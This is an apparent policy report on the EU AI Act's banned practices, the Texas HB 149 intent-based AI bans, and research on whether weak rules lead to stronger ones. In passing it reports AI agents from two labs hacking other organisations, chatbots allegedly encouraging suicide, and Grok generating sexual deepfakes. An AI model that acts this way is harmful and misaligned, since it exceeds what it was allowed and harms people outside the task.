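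The ban on emotion recognition prohibits employers from inferring their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not protect their customers. The same call-centre software can therefore be legal to use on customers but illegal to use on staff. Under the guidelines, an employer that uses a product to infer workers' emotions breaks the ban even if the supplier's terms of use forbid that use.

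CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* notes that the scraping ban covers faces but not other biometric data, such as voice samples. Police can seek permission to use live facial recognition in cases of serious crime. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, they may not use it to identify a shoplifter or set up cameras at a busy festival to look for potential criminals.

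The Act also excludes military and national security uses, along with research done before a product reaches the market. A developer may therefore test techniques that would count as manipulation in a consumer app. The research exemption doesn't cover real-world trials, and the guidelines give the example of a city that recruits volunteers to test facial recognition in the streets during carnival. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identifies an inconsistency between the guidelines, which cover systems an organisation develops for its own use, and the Act, which exempts development before release. This makes it unclear when an in-house project becomes subject to the bans.

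As in the treaties on the seabed and on blinding lasers, the drafters left room for what governments wanted to keep. They gave police exceptions and exempted intelligence agencies completely. Most of the uses allowed by an exception are still regulated as high-risk, so protection against them depends on when the high-risk duties begin.

### What the bans have changed so far

The bans applied for their first eighteen months without a working system of enforcement. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) dates the start of the enforcement rules to 2 August 2026 and notes that member states were still choosing the responsible authorities that May. The Future of Privacy Forum dates the start of the rules a year earlier, but found that no authority had announced any action by early 2026. Claims of Article 5 fines before August 2026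 are therefore almost certainly wrong.

No company is known to have withdrawn a major product from Europe and given Article 5 as the reason. Some may have withdrawn products because of it without saying so, since companies seldom give a coming ban as their reason for dropping a feature. The best-known retreats from emotion recognition came before the ban. HireVue, an American maker of interview software, said in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire tools that inferred emotions from faces, partly because experts don't agree on what emotions are. The ban can't have had much influence on either decision, because the EU's first draft, published in April 2021, did not ban emotion recognition at work.

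Soon after the bans began, Hungary's government wanted to use AI in a way close to what they prohibit. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that targeted the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending was a minor offence, much less serious than the crimes for which Article 5 allows live facial recognition. Critics said the law breached the AI Act, though this depended partly on whether matching photographs after an event counts as "real-time". The march drew a very large crowd in June, and the police took no action against those who attended. The size of the crowd probably explains this better than the ban, which nobody could yet enforce.

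The EU has had more means of enforcement since August. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, was adding 38 staff. The office can search company premises, order access to AI systems, and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. It shares the work with national authorities, and some countries split their part among several bodies. Ireland's bill would have the Workplace Relations Commission oversee emotion recognition at work and the central bank oversee banned practices in finance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" before using its formal powers over general-purpose models.

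The first reported investigation concerns hacking by AI agents, which is not one of the practices banned by Article 5. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The headline of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) suggests that no Article 5 case preceded this investigation, and no authority is known to have opened a case under any of the original eight bans.

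### The Commission's review of May 2026

The Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether the list of bans needs changing. Its first report, dated 20 May 2026, found little demand for change. Most member states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to amend the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They also said they had almost no practical experience to judge by, since the bans had applied for just over three months and nobody was enforcing them.

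The Commission also received 547 responses, 150 of them from companies, to a public consultation in the summer of 2025 that was mainly about the high-risk rules. Slightly more than 10 percent of respondents proposed new bans, while about 20 percent wanted to add to the high-risk list. Most did not ask to remove any existing ban, but the results may overstate satisfaction because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as content with the existing bans.

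A search of incident reports was more informative. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents worldwide that an OECD database had collected, mostly from news coverage, between January 2024 and May 2025. Roughly 750, about a fifth, involved practices that Article 5 bans or that seemed harmful enough to consider banning. The banned practices among them included live biometric identification and emotion recognition at work, so people somewhere were still doing these things. The Commission could not say how many of the incidents took place in Europe.

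One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malware. The Commission thought other laws covered the problem, but marked it for monitoring. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. The proposed ban would probably not have applied, because neither company built those models to spread malware.

The Commission said it would recommend a new ban only if a harmful practice missing from the list has appeared and other EU laws leave a gap in covering it. Because this test requires evidence of harm, the Commission will rarely propose a slack ban. Waiting for harm also loses the main advantage that defenders claim for slack bans, which is that legislators can pass them before anyone has a business to protect.

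The only practice that clearly met both conditions was making sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, including sexual images of children. The Commission had considered whether the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people might apply, but concluded that they didn't, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

### How sexual deepfakes joined the list

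In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. The draft made no changes to Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. The Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened formal investigations into AI-generated images of this kind, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026 that several political groups in the European Parliament and several governments wanted to add sexual deepfakes and child abuse material to the list.

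The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans supplying or using AI that generates realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Commission's *AI Act* page lists them together as the ninth prohibited practice.

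These bans constrained existing businesses, since "nudification" apps, which alter photographs to make people appear nude, had paying customers. A supplier that never intended to produce such images also breaks the law if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result of its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters on prompts and outputs. In effect, makers of general image generators must install safeguards and keep them up to date. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

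The fines may matter less to the apps that exist only to undress people than to large companies such as X, which have much more to lose. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the maximum for small companies is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is *lower*. An app with €1 million in yearly sales would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. Its owners might also be anonymous or based abroad, and would then be as hard to fine as Clearview.

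The existing list made the new bans easier to draft. Legislators inserted them into Article 5, reused its terms and fines, and cited the clause that requires the list to stay under review. Nobody had to argue about whether the EU should ban AI practices at all. The Commission could also compare the new problem with the existing bans and point to a specific gap.

But the list offered no procedural shortcut, because changing Article 5 takes a new law, whereas the Commission can add to the high-risk list by itself, within limits. The omnibus happened to be going through Parliament when the scandal broke, and it had to pass before August 2026 to serve its main purpose. Countries without such a list also acted. The United States made it a crime in May 2025 to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, and Britain moved to outlaw nudification tools. The EU would therefore probably have legislated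 without the list, though perhaps more slowly or through criminal law.

The existing list of bans made it somewhat easier to add new ones, but the bans on uses no firm planned contributed little to this. A list banning only face scraping and emotion recognition at work, which firms were actually selling, would have given the drafters the same place to put the new clauses.

### The postponed duties

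The same law postponed the high-risk duties. Those for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit were moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, were moved to 2 August 2028. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

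*AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, from the British research institute BISI, describes the omnibus as a retreat from the EU's "regulation-first" approach that also fast-tracked the deepfake ban. The order of events suggests that the ban did not replace the high-risk duties, because the Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, before the Grok scandal and before anyone had attached a new ban to the bill. The standards for those duties were also late.

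The ban may still have made the delay easier to pass. Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). Its headline mentions both the simplification and the "nudifier" ban. In that final vote, a member who wanted the ban but opposed the delay had to accept or reject them together. Showing a substitution effect would require evidence that members accepted the delay because of the ban. The vote totals can't provide it, since many members may have supported both.

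The delay also weakens protection against uses exempted from the original bans, because many of them count as high-risk. A call centre that analyses its customers' emotions has had to tell them so since August 2026, but the high-risk duties for such software will not begin until December 2027.

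## The Texas law that bans only intended harms

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers almost any business with customers in the state. Some of its bans resemble those on the EU's list, but nearly all of the ones that cover private firms apply only to people who intend harm. For example, the act bans building software intended to drive people to suicide. No mainstream company sets out to do that, so the act comes close to a pure slack ban.

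### What the act forbids

The bans are in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code.

| Who is covered | Forbidden use of AI | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Encouraging suicide, self-harm, violence or crime | "Intentionally aims" to do so |
| Anyone | Unlawful discrimination by race, sex, age and similar traits | Intent |
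| Anyone | Impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution | Sole intent |
| Anyone | Making or spreading child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Sole intent |
| Anyone | Sexual text chat by a system posing as a child | Intentional development or distribution |
| Public bodies | Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment or infringes rights | Intent to assign a score |
| Public bodies | Identifying people from biometric data or scraped images without consent, if this infringes their rights | Purpose of identifying someone |

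Much of what the Texas law bans was already illegal. The deepfake clause covers only material that the state's penal code forbids, and the discrimination clause covers only discrimination that breaks some other law. The clause on constitutional rights adds little for private firms, because the Constitution mainly restrains governments. Some people want to sell a few of the banned things, such as sexual chatbots that imitate children, but for many of them the cost of breaking the law, *c* in the decision rule, was already well above zero.

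The act does not define intent. Companies rarely write down a harmful purpose, so the state would have to infer one from emails, design documents or advertising. A March 2025 draft would have required courts to consider marketing materials and terms of use when judging what a deepfake system was for, but legislators left that requirement out of the final text.

"Sole intent" is even harder to prove. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a company breaks the constitutional clause only if impairing rights was its sole reason for building or adopting the system. The owner of an app that undresses people in photographs might likewise point out that the app also removes backgrounds. He might even say that he only wanted to make money, though a court would probably reject that defense because it would exempt every commercial product.

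An intent test can also apply to a company that has harmed nobody. Shook, Hardy & Bacon note that a company breaks the law if it builds a system in order to discriminate, even if the system never discriminates against anyone.

### A hiring tool that nobody meant to be unfair

Suppose a Houston company trains a program on its past hires and uses it to rank applicants. Few of those hires had gaps in their careers, so the program ranks applicants with gaps lower. It recommends 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so women pass at three-fifths the rate of men. Federal guidelines treat anything below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. Under federal employment law, a rejected woman can sue without showing that anyone wanted to exclude women, and the company then has to show that its ranking is related to the job and necessary.

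Those numbers would not be enough under HB 149, because a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group) "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent. The attorney general would need other evidence, such as a message showing that a manager liked the program because it screened out mothers.

Now suppose the company audits the program, finds the gap and keeps using the program because it saves time. The company knows about the effect on women but isn't using the program to cause it. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the US Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If Texas courts adopt that test, the company has probably not broken HB 149. The law's words "by itself" still allow a court to weigh the audit alongside other evidence.

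The act may not protect job applicants. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon reads it as covering only Texans acting in a personal or household capacity, which leaves out people looking for work. That reading is disputable because the discrimination clause refers to protected classes, not consumers.

The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) says witnesses warned legislators about AI systems that may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers. The Houston program is such a system, and the ban does not cover it.

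### How the duties disappeared

The first draft would have dealt with the hiring tool directly. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* as HB 1709 in December 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that weigh heavily in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or health care. It exempted small businesses.

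Under HB 1709, the Houston company would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. It would have assessed the program every year, including its risk of discriminating, and told applicants that they were dealing with AI and which factors it used. If it found discrimination, it would have had to notify the authorities and the people affected. The program's supplier would have owed it a written report on known limitations. (The draft's definition of a consumer also left out people acting in an employment context, but it expressly listed employment among the decisions it covered.)

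Capriglione refiled the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* in March 2025 as HB 149. The new version no longer included the duties, and most of its bans now depended on intent.

| | HB 1709, December 2024 | HB 149 as filed, March 2025 | HB 149 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Right to appeal an AI decision | Yes | Yes | No |
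| Social scoring ban | Everyone | Public bodies | Public bodies |
| Sexual deepfake ban | Any system "capable of producing" them | Sole intent | Sole intent |
| Grounds for demanding documents | Reasonable cause to suspect a violation | One complaint | One complaint |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Local rules overridden | Those on high-risk AI | Those on any AI use | Those on any AI use |

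The final act keeps one remnant of the old duties. It presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care.

Exactly who asked for the cuts is unclear. *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), from TCAI, an advocacy group that testifies on AI bills, says HB 1709 met "aggressive pushback from the tech industry and free-market groups" but names none of them. The law firm Davis Polk links the cuts to President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which called for removing burdensome requirements on AI developers. NY1 (2025) reported that even after the cuts, critics said the bill could hold back American firms competing with China.

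The slimmer bill passed easily. LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025) records that the Texas House passed it by 146 votes to 3 in April and the Senate by 31 to 0 in May. The House then accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June.

HB 1709 contained both the bans and the duties, so nobody offered the bans as a substitute. Opponents attacked the duties, which were more expensive to comply with, and the bans survived in a weaker form. The duties might well have failed even without the bans. Colorado had passed similar ones, and by May 2025 its governor was asking legislators to delay them. Passing HB 149 let Texas legislators say that they had regulated AI, which may have eased the pressure to do more, but the votes aren't enough to establish whether it did.

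The clause on local rules is better evidence of a substitution effect. HB 1709 would have overridden city and county rules on high-risk systems only, in exchange for statewide duties on those systems. HB 149 overrides local rules on any use of AI, including, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out, uses the act doesn't otherwise address. A Texas city can no longer require private employers to audit their hiring software. That loss is hypothetical unless some city would have done so, but HB 149 still blocks more local rules than HB 1709 would have, while placing fewer duties on companies.

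### The power to demand documents

The best argument for the act is that it matters most to firms that intend no harm. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Tech Policy Press), Ferraro and Saber (2025) predict that it will "subject many private enterprises to regulatory review and few to actual punishment". Both are lawyers at Crowell & Moring, which advises companies on such matters, so they have some reason to stress the risk.

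Any consumer can file a complaint on the attorney general's website. The attorney general may then send the company a civil investigative demand, a legally binding order to hand over information. He can ask for

- the system's purpose, intended use and benefits
- the type of data used to train it
- the inputs it processes and the outputs it produces
- the measures of its performance, and its known limitations
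- the monitoring and safeguards in place after release
- any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation.

Most of the list comes from the impact assessment in HB 1709. That draft would have made companies write the material down every year, and the attorney general could have demanded it only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Under HB 149, a company has to produce the material only if asked, but a single complaint is enough for the attorney general to ask. Ferraro and Saber note that nobody has to swear to the complaint or check it. In their example, a Texan complains that a chatbot censors him in violation of the First Amendment. The complaint would probably fail in court because the First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, but the attorney general could still demand documents from both the Texas firm that offers the chatbot and the out-of-state developer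 that built the model.

This power can change behaviour even when nobody wants to do what the act forbids. A company that expects a demand has reason to test its system, record its purpose and prepare answers, as Ferraro and Saber advise. Our Houston employer might find the gap between men and women while preparing those answers. HB 149 would not require it to close the gap, but the documents could help a rejected applicant who sued under federal law, if she could obtain them.

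However, the attorney general, Ken Paxton, could already investigate companies that made misleading claims about AI. In August 2025, before HB 149 applied, he sent civil investigative demands to two AI developers whose chatbots allegedly posed as mental health professionals. He relied on consumer protection law, according to the law firm Hudson Cook. HB 149 adds a list of technical questions he can ask and a low threshold for asking them.

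Punishing anyone under the act is much harder. Only the attorney general can sue. He must first send a written notice, wait 60 days, and drop the matter if the company fixes the violation, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent another. The penalties for a company that does not are

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that could have been fixed
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that could not
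- $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

A licensed business can also lose its licence or pay up to $100,000 more, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended the extra penalty.

The right to fix violations keeps *c* low. Suppose a company earns $5,000 a day from a forbidden use, receives a notice after 300 days and stops 59 days later. If stopping counts as a fix, the company keeps about $1.8 million and pays nothing under the act.

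The defences narrow the law further. A developer is not liable when somebody else uses its system for a forbidden purpose. A company is also not liable for a violation it discovers through user feedback, testing or following state guidelines. The same applies to a violation found through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. These defences suit a law about carelessness better than one about intent, because testing rarely reveals whether a company intended harm. They do reward companies for testing, which HB 1709 would have required.

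Texas also lets approved companies test AI products for up to 36 months with some other state rules suspended, but it cannot suspend these bans. Legislators could insist on this without limiting the programme much, since few applicants would want to break the bans.

### The first eleven months

By early December 2026, no suit, settlement or investigation under HB 149 had become public, though Paxton had been actively pursuing technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) lists his cases up to late May, including suits against Netflix, Meta and Discord and an investigation of Meta's AI glasses. It attributes none of them to HB 149. Most relied on the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's general law against misleading consumers.

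On 23 October, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office said that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and had helped mass shooters (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). HB 149 names both kinds of harm, but the suit's only two counts are under other laws, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a children's online safety law, according to *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI responded that it works with experts to improve its safeguards and wants rules for the whole industry (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

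The intent requirement probably explains much of this choice. Paxton's office accuses OpenAI of pursuing growth "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT", which alleges knowledge, as the Houston company had after its audit. Proving that OpenAI built ChatGPT to encourage suicide would be far harder. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that, in the state's view, the older law doesn't even require it to show that a consumer relied on a false statement or was harmed by it. In return, Paxton accepted a maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation instead of as much as $200,000.

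Timing may also have mattered. Two of the incidents in the petition, a teenager's death and a university shooting, took place in 2025, before HB 149 applied. If Paxton sent OpenAI a notice under HB 149 on the day he filed the suit, he could not add a claim under the act until 22 December.

The scandal over Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, shows the effect of the change in wording. HB 1709 would have banned any system capable of producing illegal sexual deepfakes, which covers Grok but also many ordinary image generators. HB 149 bans a system only if the developer's sole intent was to produce such material, and a general-purpose chatbot has many other uses. California's attorney general opened an investigation, while Texas had taken no action against Musk by late October, Klibanoff reported. Musk was also funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, so the law's wording may not be the only reason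 Texas hadn't acted.

The act may have been used even though there are no public cases. The attorney general can send demands and notices without announcing them, and a company that fixes a violation within 60 days may never appear in court. Some firms may have written risk policies because of the act. But when Paxton wanted to punish a company for one of the harms that HB 149 lists, he used laws that did not require him to prove the company intended that harm.

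Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the November election for attorney general, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*, so he, not Paxton, will decide how Texas uses the act next year. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that Johnson and the incoming governor have both promised more regulation of industry. Johnson could start using the power to demand documents as soon as he takes office, but he would need the legislature to change the intent standard.

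## Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones or replace them

Two treaties on the ozone layer are the usual example of a weak agreement leading to a strong one. The 1985 treaty required no cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone, but the 1987 treaty required its members to halve their use of the main ones, and by 1992 governments had agreed to stop using them almost entirely. Other evidence suggests that weak rules can block stronger ones. In experiments, people who are offered a mild measure often become less willing to support a costly one, and a weak national law can prevent states from passing stricter ones.

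### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The European Community instead capped its factories' capacity to make CFCs, at a level well above what they were producing. When governments negotiated a treaty in the early 1980s, each side proposed that the world adopt the rule it already followed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on sprays, while the Community wanted a cap on capacity.

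Neither gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no controls. Its parties promised "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer and agreed to cooperate on research and share data. The text mentions CFCs only in an annex on substances to study. But the convention provided for a secretariat, regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols. In a separate resolution, the delegates asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the talks on controls and aim for a conference in 1987.

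That conference produced the Montreal Protocol, which governments then tightened several times.

| Year | Agreement | Limit on CFCs in richer countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | None | Research, data and meetings |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | 50 percent cut by 1999 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| 1990 | London amendment | End by 2000 | More chemicals; a fund for poorer countries |
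| 1992 | Copenhagen amendment | End by 1996 | Limits on some of the first CFC substitutes |
| 2016 | Kigali amendment | Already ended | Cuts in later substitutes that warm the climate |

The Vienna Convention came into force in September 1988, a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, so its legal obligations can't have caused the protocol. The convention did contribute a mandate to keep negotiating, a target date, and a group of officials who already knew the science and each other. Some of this predated the convention, because the UN Environment Programme had been coordinating ozone research since 1977.

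Several other things changed between the two treaties. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by a third or more. Negotiators mostly set this "ozone hole" aside because nobody had established its cause, but the discovery kept ozone loss in the news. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. A lawsuit by an environmental group had also given the US government a timetable for deciding on its own controls. American producers therefore wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, and members of Congress proposed restricting imports from countries that refused.

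Without the convention, these pressures would probably still have led to a treaty on CFCs, perhaps a year or two later. The case that one rule led to a stronger one is better for the period after 1987, but by then the starting point was the Montreal Protocol, which was no longer a weak rule. It let a two-thirds majority speed up the cuts for chemicals it already covered, and the new timetable applied to every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical still took an amendment, which applied only to states that ratified it. Expert panels had to report on the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. By 1990 they could tell governments that the damage was worse, and replacing CFCs easier, than expected.

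The Seabed Treaty also had review conferences and a promise to negotiate further, but no stricter agreement followed. Nobody had discovered a new danger on the ocean floor, and no industry stood to gain from tighter rules. Meetings don't seem to produce stronger rules if no member wants them.

### First steps in climate policy

*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) draws on the experience of Germany and California to try to explain when an easy first step helps. It starts with the barriers that keep a government from adopting a strict climate policy now, such as high costs, opposition from those who would pay, weak institutions, and fear that other countries will do nothing. In this framework, a useful early policy lowers at least one of these barriers.

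Germany's support for solar power is a good example. From 2000 the government guaranteed high prices for solar electricity fed into the grid. This was an expensive way to cut carbon, but it helped create a mass market, and panels became much cheaper. It also gave installers and households with panels a reason to defend the policy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* argues that climate policy at first threatens powerful incumbents and has no strong interest groups behind it, so the first measures should help create them.

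In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle applied the idea to EU energy and climate policies and found that sequencing mattered both within and between policies. Design choices that may have helped rules to tighten included tools for controlling costs, compensation for reluctant governments and ways to learn from experience. The EU could also move decisions from national governments to Brussels.

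One objection to case studies like these is that researchers pick policies that did get stricter. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, write that the idea of sequencing is influential but has little evidence beyond selected cases. They examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found that other policies consistently came before carbon pricing. This finding doesn't explain why the policies came in that order. Governments might adopt easy policies first because they are easy, then turn to carbon pricing once the public is more worried about the climate.

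This research suggests that a slack ban does little to bring about stricter rules. Nobody was using what it forbids, so it doesn't make doing without it any easier, and it creates no industry that would profit from a stricter rule. It may establish that a legislature is entitled to regulate the subject, which helps where opponents dispute it. Duties that require some work are more likely to lead to stronger rules. For example, a law that makes developers test their models creates demand for testing companies, which then have an interest in keeping the law and extending it.

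### Starting with everyone or with the keenest

A related debate is about which countries should join a treaty first. A treaty that every country will accept may have to require very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that states can do better by starting with those that want the most cooperation and admitting the others later, in order of how much cooperation they want.

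Suppose five countries of equal size are negotiating cuts to a pollutant. The largest cuts they would accept as part of a deal are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If all five must agree on one figure, they settle on 10 percent, for a total of 50 points. If the three most willing countries start without the others, they can agree on 30 percent, for a total of 90 points. The other two may later join on those terms if exclusion starts to hurt them or their opinions change. If the founders had admitted everyone at the start, they would have needed the most reluctant member's consent to go beyond 10 percent.

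Downs and colleagues conclude that admitting members sequentially greatly reduces the trade-off between breadth and depth. They evaluated the argument using the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. This is a reason to distrust a weak universal rule as a first step, because such a rule gives the members who most want to delay a vote on the next step. Under sequential admission, they have to accept what the founders chose.

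The political scientist Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off arises only because every member in the model must accept the same obligation. If each of the five countries can have its own target, all of them can join and their cuts add up to 150 points. The Montreal Protocol partly did this by giving developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to make their cuts. Gilligan's solution is harder to apply to a ban. A treaty can require one country to cut CFCs by 50 percent and another by 10 percent, but it makes less sense to let one country deploy half as many banned weapons as another, especially if a single weapon is dangerous.

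American states have been regulating AI in roughly the order that Downs and colleagues recommend. California required developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. A national rule could extend these duties to reluctant states, or it could stop the keen ones from going further.

### Experiments on mild measures

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can head off strict laws by restraining themselves a little. They ran experiments on voters, government officials, and environmental activists reached through Audubon, a bird conservation group. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by firms made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

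That last finding matters for slack bans because an entire industry can easily promise not to do something that none of its members wants to do. Some firms would usually decline to join a demanding pledge, and their absence would remind people why a law might be needed.

A second group of researchers studied a mild and a strong government measure. The mild one was a nudge that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The strong one was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the first experiment, which had 201 participants, 70 percent of those who could choose only between the tax and doing nothing supported the tax. Support for the tax was 55 percent among those who could also choose the nudge or both measures.

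The researchers repeated this in five more experiments, some of which varied the order of the questions instead of which options were available. The table compares support for the strong measure when the nudge was absent or asked about later with support when the nudge was available or asked about first.

| Participants | Strong measure | Without the nudge, or before it | With the nudge, or after it |
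|---|---|---|---|
| 201 members of the public | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 401 members of the public | Carbon tax | 72% | 63%* |
| 399 members of the public | Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 46% | 38%* |
| About 400 members of the public | Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 409 members of the public | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 401 members of the public | Higher social security tax | 59% | 41% |
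| 321 policy school graduates | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| 320 policy school graduates | Higher social security tax | 64% | 54%* |
| 379 members of the public | Carbon tax | 70% | 60%* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

(For social security, the nudge enrolled employees in a workplace pension by default.) More than half of the graduates had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, so expertise did not remove the effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, because support fell by 8 points in the third row and 19 in the fourth, even though the two tests were almost the same. The average drop across all the environmental experiments was 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider fairly small.

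A nudge reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 percent when the researchers offered the pension nudge alongside it, which suggests that people weren't just reluctant to choose two policies at once. They seem to have hoped that the cheap nudge would make the expensive tax unnecessary. In most of the experiments, they rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the nudge would have cut emissions far less.

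In the final experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 72 percent among participants told that the nudge would do little about total emissions, compared with 60 percent among those who heard about the nudge without this warning. Telling people that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support to 73 percent. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the nudge, which stayed around 80 percent.

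If the result carries over to AI, legislators could pass a slack ban without weakening support for costlier rules, provided they told the public how little it would change. A bill's sponsors have little reason to do that. The finding about unrelated problems suggests that a ban on chatbots designed to encourage suicide might reduce demand for other rules on chatbots and mental health, but not for rules on hiring software. But if voters think of AI as a single problem, any AI law might satisfy some of them.

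Not all experiments find a substitution effect. Two studies of corporate practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry tested whether voluntary change makes people think a law is unnecessary or alerts them to a problem that needs one. The results suggest that announced changes can increase public support for a law. This could fit with the findings of Malhotra and colleagues if people react differently when a few companies change than when a whole industry does. When one supermarket chain drops battery eggs, a law would make its rivals do the same, but when every chain has promised to drop them, a law may look redundant.

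No known experiment has tested either effect on AI rules. These studies also all measure opinions at one moment, while stepping-stone effects may take years and work through officials and lobbies. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the Review of Economic Studies, does consider behaviour over time. In its model, the possibility that firms will regulate themselves saves the government administrative costs but also causes delays, because the regulator and activists wait to see whether firms act first.

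### Preemption

A weak federal law can replace stronger state laws through preemption, because federal law in the United States overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can make the federal standard a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them to.

A national law that overrides stricter state laws can reduce protection. Suppose, using the invented figures given earlier for a pledge and a statute, that a strict state law makes a forbidden use cost a firm 40 and so prevents it in 25 percent of cases. Congress then passes a national law under which the cost is only 5, which prevents the use in 3.1 percent of cases. If the national law is a floor, it adds a little protection in states without a law and leaves the stricter state laws in place. If it is a ceiling, it replaces them, and it prevents less in total than they did if they covered more than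 an eighth of the firm's business. California has almost an eighth of the US population. The loss is greater if the firm would have followed the strictest state's rule nationwide to avoid running two versions of its product.

A federal ban on something no firm plans could have large effects if it also barred states from setting stricter rules, because that would remove state rules that do constrain firms. The Texas act does this on a smaller scale by overriding city and county rules on AI.

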